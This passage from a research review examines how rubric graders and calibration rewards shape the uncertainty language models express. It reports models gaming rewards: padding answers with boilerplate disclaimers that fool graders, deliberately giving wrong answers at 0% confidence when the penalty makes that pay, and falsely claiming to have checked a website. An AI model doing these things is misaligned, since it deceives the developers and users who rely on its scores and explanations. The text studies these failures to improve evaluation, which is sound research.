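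A criterion about the cold remedy would fix this, but somebody would have to write one for every question. To save that work, Yang and colleagues condensed part of HealthBench into 29 reusable criteria. They argue, for example, that criteria about recognising missing information and asking for clarification test the same skill. That seems right, but a reusable criterion can't mention the cold remedy, so the grader has to work out which detail is missing.

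Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, give some evidence that criteria written for a particular question work better than generic ones. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to medical questions, had another model plant one error in each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. In the clinical review, 80% of judgements were that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two versions most often tied. On HealthBench, the AUROC was 0.599, with ties counted as half, so the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher was only about 20 percentage points above the share in which the altered one did. Question-specific criteria did better than generic ones, at 0.61 against 0.54, though neither did well.

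One of the 13 kinds of planted error was overconfidence, such as telling a user that a condition is "definitely" cancer. The scores above combine all 13 kinds, so they don't show how well rubrics catch overconfidence. The reviewers often disagreed about whether overconfidence was clinically significant, because it changes how sure the answer sounds rather than what it recommends. Experts may disagree about missing caveats in the same way.

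### A five-level scale for expressed uncertainty

Most rubric criteria allow only a yes or a no. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) instead uses a scale from 1 to 5 to score how well an answer expresses uncertainty. The table summarises the levels, with invented versions of the headache answer as examples.

| Score | What the answer does | Example |
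|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sounds certain when there is real ambiguity | "Yes, that's safe." |
| 2 | Hedges generically | "Yes, but please consult a doctor." |
| 3 | Names the source of the doubt | "I can't say without knowing which cold remedy you're taking." |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing | "Two tablets is a normal adult dose. I don't know if it's safe with your cold remedy, because you haven't said what's in it." |
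| 5 | Separates established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions, explains the doubt and, where relevant, gives a proportionate next step | "Two tablets is a normal adult dose, but your cold remedy may also contain paracetamol, and together they could be too much. Check its ingredients first." |

The scale gives credit for most parts of a scoped limitation. An answer that only tells the user to see a doctor can't score above 2, but it still scores higher than one with no caveat. If a developer used the scale as a training reward, a model that wrote overconfident answers could gain a point on each ambiguous question by adding the same disclaimer.

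The researchers haven't tested whether raters agree when they use the scale. Scores of 3 and 4 look especially hard to tell apart, because an answer can name one source of doubt correctly and still be too confident about something else. The scale also applies to a single answer, so it can't measure calibration.

In the same rubric, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo also limit how far an answer's strengths can make up for an omission. If an answer fails to ask for information essential to the decision, its score for seeking information normally can't exceed 2, however many other useful questions it asks. They haven't tested this rule either, but it addresses a weakness of the weighted sum that matters a great deal in training.

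### How often graders agree with experts

How well a rubric works depends on the grader that applies it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on 34 HealthBench criteria that a panel of physicians had agreed on. It measured agreement with a balanced F1 score, on which guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1.

| Theme | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average physician |
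|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Context seeking | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hedging | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Complex responses | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| All 34 criteria | 0.62 | 0.65 |

On the nine hedging criteria, the judge agreed with physicians somewhat less than physicians agreed with one another (0.66). The agreement between physicians is probably the more important figure. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer has handled uncertainty well, so even a judge that perfectly imitated one physician would often conflict with another.

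Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert labels in each field. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B all scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure similar to the one in the table. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table because they come from different answers and criteria. The gap of about five points between graders became very large when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against them.

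### How a model learns to exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rubric scores as its reward. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, they checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. They counted a criterion as wrongly credited if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all marked it as unmet.

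With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, as the model increasingly learned to satisfy the grader rather than the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The researchers then classified more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria. Two kinds of mistake seem especially relevant to caveats. In "topical alignment" (21.1% of cases), the grader checks only that the answer is on the right topic. In "missing supporting element" (16.6%), the grader credits an answer that makes the main claim but omits the required reason, contrast or qualifier. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to warn that the cold remedy may contain paracetamol, and to explain that this is uncertain because the user hasn't named the remedy. A grader making the first mistake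 would accept "be careful when combining medicines". A grader making the second would accept "cold remedies can contain paracetamol", even though the answer doesn't mention that the user hasn't named theirs.

Even with a better grader, the rubric itself may reward the wrong things. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. The trained model's answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

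After training, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the model met, by weight, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise of any category. But the safety rating from judges without the rubric slipped from 5.76 to 5.61, on a seven-point scale whose top level requires "appropriate caveats". The safety rating also covers harmful advice, so worse recommendations could have offset better caveats. Still, one would expect this pattern if the model had mostly learned to add boilerplate.

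### When other points make up for a missing caveat

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to a different part of the system, the weighted sum, which lets an answer miss the most important criterion and recover the points by meeting several easy ones. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

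They then trained Qwen3-4B with the summed reward and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is its score on the 34 agreed criteria, which they kept out of training. These cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both agreed criteria for that case.

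Appropriateness scores fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the model that supplied the training reward. Scores fell with all three judges, so the decline is probably real, but its exact size varies too much between judges to be reliable.

Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length in training made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, at 27.1. Grouping related criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of them, raised appropriateness to 34.9 with the wording of the criteria unchanged. Rewriting each group as a short description, with a condition that would make the answer fail, raised it to 36.8. Coverage also rose slightly, but appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1.

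Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to how the points are added up. The second paper's results suggest that both are right. Adding one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 without any grouping. That gain was almost as large as the one from grouping the original criteria. Combining the extra criterion with the rewritten groups raised appropriateness to 43.1. However, the extra criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some of the gain may come from training on what the evaluation measures.

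Neither study isolates caveats in these main results. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report which grading mistakes involved caveats, and the appropriateness score combines hedging with six other themes. The claim that a model trained this way would drop an important caveat and make up the points elsewhere is therefore an inference.

A separate test on science questions suggests some caution about that inference. In it, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored appropriateness on four criteria, one of which was whether the answer separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The total score fell by 12 to 13 points after training with the summed reward. The reported changes in the other three criteria account for nearly all of that drop, so the uncertainty criterion can have moved by only about five points in either direction. The loss came mostly from redundant material and answers that didn't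 fit the user's situation.

### A weak and a strong criterion for the same caveat

Suppose a developer wants a rubric to reward the caveat about the cold remedy. A weak criterion would be "The answer warns about combining medicines."

A strong criterion would be: "The answer says that the cold remedy may already contain paracetamol, notes that the user hasn't named the remedy, and tells them to check the ingredients before taking the tablets. A general warning about combining medicines does not count."

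Answer A, the first of two example answers, is "Yes, two 500 mg tablets is a normal adult dose. Take care when combining medicines. Rest, drink plenty of water, and see a doctor if the headache lasts more than a few days."

Answer B is "Two 500 mg tablets is a normal adult dose, but your cold remedy may already contain paracetamol, and you haven't said which one it is. Check its ingredients before you take the tablets."

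Both answers meet the weak criterion, but only Answer B meets the strong one. The rest of the rubric also matters. Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for the normal dose, 3 for the caveat, 2 for advice to rest and drink water, and 2 for saying when to see a doctor.

| Rubric | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak criterion, points added up | 10 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Strong criterion, points added up | 7 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
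| Strong criterion, dose and caveat grouped | 4 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |

The strong criterion narrows the gap, but Answer A still wins because its general advice makes up for the missing caveat. In the last row, the 3 points for the dose count only if the answer also includes the caveat, and the other two criteria are grouped separately. Answer B now wins, which fits the purpose of the question because the normal dose is of little use to someone who may already have taken paracetamol.

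The strong criterion also has a weakness, because it has three parts. The most common grading mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found was giving credit when an answer met only some parts of a criterion (32.9% of cases for "missing conjunct" alone). A developer could reduce this risk by asking the grader about each part separately, then using ordinary code to award the points only if all three answers are yes. This would take more work per question but give the grader simpler decisions.

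Whoever writes the criterion also has to anticipate what the answer should be unsure about. That is fairly easy here because the question doesn't name the remedy, but it is harder when the doubt comes from a mistake that appears only in the model's answer. Farrow and colleagues found that wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors rubrics caught least well, because there are too many possible mistakes to list in advance.

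Rewarding specific caveats could also teach a model to invent them. A developer could subtract points for made-up reasons for doubt, but the grader would have to distinguish them from real ones. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for fabricated evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the planted cases but also frequently flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. A grader that penalises invented caveats could similarly mark down a correct warning because it concerns something missing from the grader's training data.

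## How training shapes expressed uncertainty

Many benchmarks and training tasks use an answer key instead of a rubric, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including HLE and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. HLE also publishes calibration errors, but its main score is accuracy. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. The same researchers repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026).

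Initial training on text tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, so it is an unlikely source of overconfidence. This stage penalises a model more when it gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. If the model's high probabilities were all somewhat too high, lowering them together would reduce the penalty, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Consistent with this account, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after initial training and less so after reinforcement learning.

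### A penalty that sets a threshold

The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

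Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and his co-authors want to state the confidence threshold, t, in the instructions because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. A model given the threshold can adjust its caution, and a tester can vary t to check whether it does.

Even with a threshold, the grader can only mark an answer right, wrong or an abstention. In an answer to the PostgreSQL question, a warning about transactions adds no points, whichever mark the answer gets. The paper acknowledges that these categories are incomplete and ignore degrees of uncertainty.

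### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence with every answer and score both. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence, which is the Brier score for one answer:

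Reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence c equals p, the true chance of being right, so stating that chance earns the highest expected reward, p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance would earn at most 0.16 on average.

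The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the table below, the "other" columns show averages across six datasets that the model had not trained on.

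| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond initial training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

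A model trained with a reward for correctness alone stated near-total confidence in almost every answer, and its AUROC was no better than chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR, which also rewards calibration, nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the university's announcement of the work, reports a cut in calibration error of up to 90%, which matches the result on HotpotQA. On the unfamiliar datasets, average error fell by a little over half, to 0.21, which is still large. That average includes some odd results. On CommonsenseQA, an easy test, RLCR's calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only model. Both models got about 91% right, so the RLCR model must have been far too cautious, while the other model's usual near-certainty happened to be close to its actual accuracy.

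Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention. A model got 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so declining scored better on average when its chance of being right was below 50%. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than with the correctness reward. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this model had not been trained to state its confidence as a number and was instructed not to abstain during the test. Still, the result suggests that training a model to abstain does little to calibrate the confidence it expresses when it answers.

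### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR has to reward correctness as well as calibration, because a model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the calibration reward, its accuracy fell to zero.

Too much weight on calibration causes a milder version of the same problem. If the squared error counts double, an honest model expects

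p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The expected score for an honest attempt is negative whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is below 50%. At 40%, an honest attempt scores −0.08 on average and a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on questions with paragraphs missing. These are its accuracies by difficulty:

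| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some of the trained models just replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But doubling the squared-error penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to zero on another. Damani and colleagues used a larger model with a logarithmic penalty and saw no collapse on HotpotQA. The algebra shows when a reward makes giving up worthwhile, but not whether a model will learn to give up in a particular training run.

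Tan and colleagues also prove a result that connects RLCR to the abstention threshold. Imagine a quiz that draws the threshold t at random and counts an answer only if its stated confidence exceeds t. If low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with a density of 2(1 − t), the average score for a right answer is

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from 0 to c = 1 − (1 − c)²

For a wrong answer, the penalty t/(1 − t) cancels the factor (1 − t), and the average is

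−∫ 2t dt from 0 to c = −c²

These are exactly RLCR's two rewards. Training with RLCR is therefore like setting the quiz at every threshold at once, and a developer who cares more about some thresholds can weight them more heavily. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned toward the error with the smaller penalty.

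### When a model never tries a low number

A reward can only teach a model about confidence figures that it actually states. Reasoning models start with a poor range. Wang and colleagues, who found that three of them seldom stated a confidence below 0.5, show why reinforcement learning doesn't easily correct this. For a simplified model that picks from a fixed list of confidence values, the push that training gives to value i is

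πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

where πᵢ is how often the model states that value and uᵢ is the reward it would earn. If a model states 30% once in a thousand answers, then even when 30% would earn 0.3 more than average, the push is only 0.0003.

In one study, training the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model had learned to switch among a few high confidence values so that their average matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. Damani and colleagues' own results were also weaker with Qwen3-8B than with the older Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.36 to 0.23 but raised its AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58, though the gain was larger on other datasets.

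Wang and colleagues widen the range of confidence the model states before reinforcement learning starts. They do this through fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each one a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a problem 20 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. The average of the targets is still 0.4, the true success rate. The training set includes every target value equally often. The model learns to state low confidence after its wrong answers but doesn't learn to reproduce the faulty reasoning, because the training ignores that part of the text. This step improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar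 accuracy.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

A failed experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much the low-confidence examples matter. Cacioli, an independent researcher, registered his plan in advance, including the result that would make him stop. He asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. He then fine-tuned it to state a confidence from 5% to 95%, based on how many of its ten answers to a question were right. To avoid teaching it false facts, he kept only questions on which its most common answer was right.

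The plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. The filter had removed nearly every question with a low target, so the model learned to give 95% as its confidence.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change he had not preregistered. AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the new model used only two confidence figures in nearly all its answers. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22% of the time, so the figures were off by 18 and 17 points. Accuracy was still about 50%. The model had learned to separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, which is useful for deciding what to check, but its percentages shouldn't be taken literally. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test absent from the training, AUROC was only 0.62. The improvement is less well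 established than the earlier failure because it comes from an unplanned analysis of one small model.

Prompting takes less work than training, since it changes only the instructions. The MetaFaith prompts described earlier made models' hedges more faithful, although much of the gain may have come from hedging more evenly. Damani and colleagues compared prompting with training directly, using confidence stated as a number. When they prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without a written analysis and 0.03 with one, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

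### Internal signals behind stated confidence

One explanation for these difficulties is that a model has a usable signal of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when it writes a confidence figure. Researchers look for such a signal with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from the network's hidden states.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They conclude that the model represents the two signals separately.

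That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hidden states have thousands of dimensions and almost any two random directions in such a space are close to perpendicular. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports the same conclusion more directly. Its probes predicted stated confidence well beyond what a confidence estimate based on token probabilities could explain, and the reverse also held.

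Miao and Ungar also showed that the confidence direction affects what a model writes. Adding it to the hidden states of Mistral-7B raised the average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. They then built a system that reads the accuracy signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match, and they report calibration four to seven times better. The system needs access to the model's internals, so a customer of a commercial chatbot couldn't use it.

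Probes often beat stated confidence in other studies too. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes nearly halved the calibration error on recall and logical reasoning, but helped only modestly with mathematics. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on one set of trivia questions stayed well calibrated on another, where the error of stated confidence more than doubled. The best signal came from layers about 60–65% of the way through the network, which may explain why Damani and colleagues, who probed the final layer, got an AUROC of only 0.55.

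Saying that the model "knows" when it is wrong overstates the evidence. Researchers train probes on answers already marked right or wrong, while an ordinary model gets no such training in stating its confidence, so part of the probe's advantage comes from the extra training. The signal in the hidden states can also be weak. In *Causal Evidence*, hidden states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of just 0.59, about the same as the token-based estimate, so a model that reported this signal perfectly would still miss many of its errors.

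Miao and Ungar found that when a model answered a question and rated its confidence in the same response, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy pointed in opposing ways in some layers, with a similarity of −0.63. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity reached +0.26. This suggests asking for the rating separately. But RLCR models can be well calibrated even though they answer and rate in one response, so training seems able to overcome the conflict.

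### Rewarding what a reader can predict

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates long answers with many claims by scoring a reader's predictions instead of a single confidence figure. The reader sees a paragraph from the model and then gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if those probabilities are calibrated.

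"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B, now long superseded, in two steps. The first step sampled many paragraphs on a topic from the model and had another model summarise them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would give 90% confidence for Alt-J and 5% for Blur. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama 2 7B to write in that style.

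The second step was reinforcement learning, with the reward

log(probability that the reader gives to the true answer)

The reward is the log of the probability that a reader assigns to the correct answer after reading the paragraph, so deliberate errors don't raise it. If a paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on one diagnosis and 30% on another, and the second is correct, the reward is log 0.3, or about −1.2. A paragraph that flatly asserted the first diagnosis might leave the reader 1% for the second, for a reward of −4.6. Human readers would have been too slow for training, so the researchers used models to extract the candidate answers from the paragraph and assign them probabilities.

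In the final tests, both human and model readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only for factual accuracy, with similar or better accuracy. For model readers, the gain also held on science and biomedical questions. The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which makes the paragraphs' effect easier to isolate but makes the test less like ordinary reading.

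The model also wrote biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on. Its paragraph on the Formula One designer Rory Byrne gives a 75% chance that he worked for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. The caveat about his birthplace is specific and correctly marks a weak point, but both candidates are wrong, since Byrne is South African. Band and colleagues note that some of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from less precise claims.

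Later work has mostly scored individual statements instead of the reader. *LoVeC* (2025) has the model attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each statement in a long answer, then rewards it for high confidence in true statements and low confidence in false ones. This shows which statements are in doubt, but requires fact-checking every statement during training. The reward also includes terms for informativeness and format, to protect the quality of the answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a similar precaution in an earlier method that rewards factual accuracy. That method also rewards detail and relevance, because a model could otherwise score well with very short answers. The rewriting method of Yeh and colleagues, described earlier, requires no retraining.

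### What developers ask for in writing

All these training experiments used small open models, so they don't show how leading companies train their own. The companies do publish documents on how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The February 2025 version added a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and discouraged excessive hedging and disclaimers.

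In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is based on what could affect the reader's decision. By that standard, the model should mention that the cold remedy may contain paracetamol, because this could stop someone from taking the tablets. Anthropic's wording is closer to faithfulness, since it compares the confidence Claude conveys with how sure it is. In practice, the two standards would lead to similar answers in most cases, and both discourage boilerplate. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

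Written guidance doesn't guarantee the behaviour, as models from both companies showed in Okumura's test on business data.

### Rewards that ignore the reason

RLCR prompts the model to explain its uncertainty but scores only the answer and the numerical confidence. An example from Damani and colleagues shows the result. Five friends watched 91 films between them, counting repeats, and the problem is to find how many different films they saw. All five watched 5 films together, three of them shared another 3, and the other two shared another 2. The model subtracted the repeats only for the films all five had watched, and answered 71 instead of 63.

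In its analysis, the model attributed its uncertainty to the sentence "Every other movie they watched was different", which it described as ambiguous, and stated a confidence of 0.6. This caveat would pass the paste test because it quotes the question, but it directs the reader to check the wrong thing. The reward was −0.6² = −0.36. It would have been the same if the model had stated 0.6 but written that it might have missed the films shared by the smaller groups.

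The model was also asked who won an oceanography award in 2018. It invented a name and gave it an appropriately low confidence of 0.25. It explained that the society's website didn't list the winner, but this explanation was false because the model had not looked at any website.

The explanations have some predictive value. Damani and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether an answer was right, and the smaller ones did better when they could read the RLCR model's analysis. The largest did about as well with an ordinary solution that lacked this analysis. The experiment didn't test whether the analysis identifies errors correctly.

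The researchers describe the analyses in mathematics as generic. To improve the analyses, they had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write step-by-step checks of 500 solutions, and fine-tuned their own model on these checks before reinforcement learning. The analyses became more specific, and AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78. Accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 44%, mostly because the model started putting stray numbers in its answers. Adding a line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 50%. Nobody scored whether the new analyses gave the right reasons.

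Ren and colleagues' training, described earlier, comes closer, because its reward depends on whether the model attributes its doubt to the question or to its own limits. But the model is still only choosing between two labels, so to reward the caveat about transactions, a developer would still need a criterion written for that question, like the one for the cold remedy.

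## How readers respond to caveats

An accurate caveat does not always change what the reader does. A developer who reads that CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY may fail inside a transaction might not doubt the answer, or might doubt it but run the command without checking the tool's settings. A developer who does check might misread the settings, or read them correctly and still not change their plan. Doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently are separate outcomes, and an experiment that measures one of them gives little evidence about the others.

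Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin draw almost the same distinctions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (June 2026), a review of experiments relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public or their staff. All 18 studies in the review's main table looked at whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six looked at whether they checked it and two at whether they doubted it. When a warning fails in such a study, we usually can't tell whether readers trusted the answer, didn't bother to check it, or checked it and missed the mistake.

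People probably overstate how often they check chatbots' answers. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, about 95% said they checked answers some of the time, and 14 people said they always did (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). In an experiment, people reported using an answer's linked sources for 64–72% of questions but clicked on a link for only 31–35% (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*). Some of them seem to have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

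### What makes readers doubt an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, which the readers never saw. The "calibration gap" is the difference between readers and model in how closely confidence matches accuracy, and the "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example from the paper, the model's internal confidence is 46%, but its explanation leads a reader to estimate 95%.

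In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied across three levels of confidence wording and three lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

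The study's design partly explains the overestimate. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would guess too high. But the design doesn't explain why longer explanations raised readers' confidence, or why readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones less accurately than the models' internal confidence did. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are long out of date, though readers' habits have probably changed less. In UC Irvine's announcement (2025), Steyvers suggests that developers could train models to write explanations that let readers gauge uncertainty, but the study changed only the prompts.

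Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots also had source icons or a sign of confidence, such as a "high" or "low" label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about how much sources agreed. People rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and rated the chatbot again.

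People who saw a confidence label rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated wrong answers lower than right ones by almost exactly the same small amount. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of labetalol that was five times too high.

After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust, while correctness made a very large one. People who already know whether an answer is right no longer need a label as evidence, so this result is only a weak argument against confidence labels. Trust did fall more after high-confidence labels, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41 after low-confidence ones, counting right and wrong answers together. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious labels, but people had also rated the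 high-confidence answers more favourably to begin with, so their trust had further to fall.

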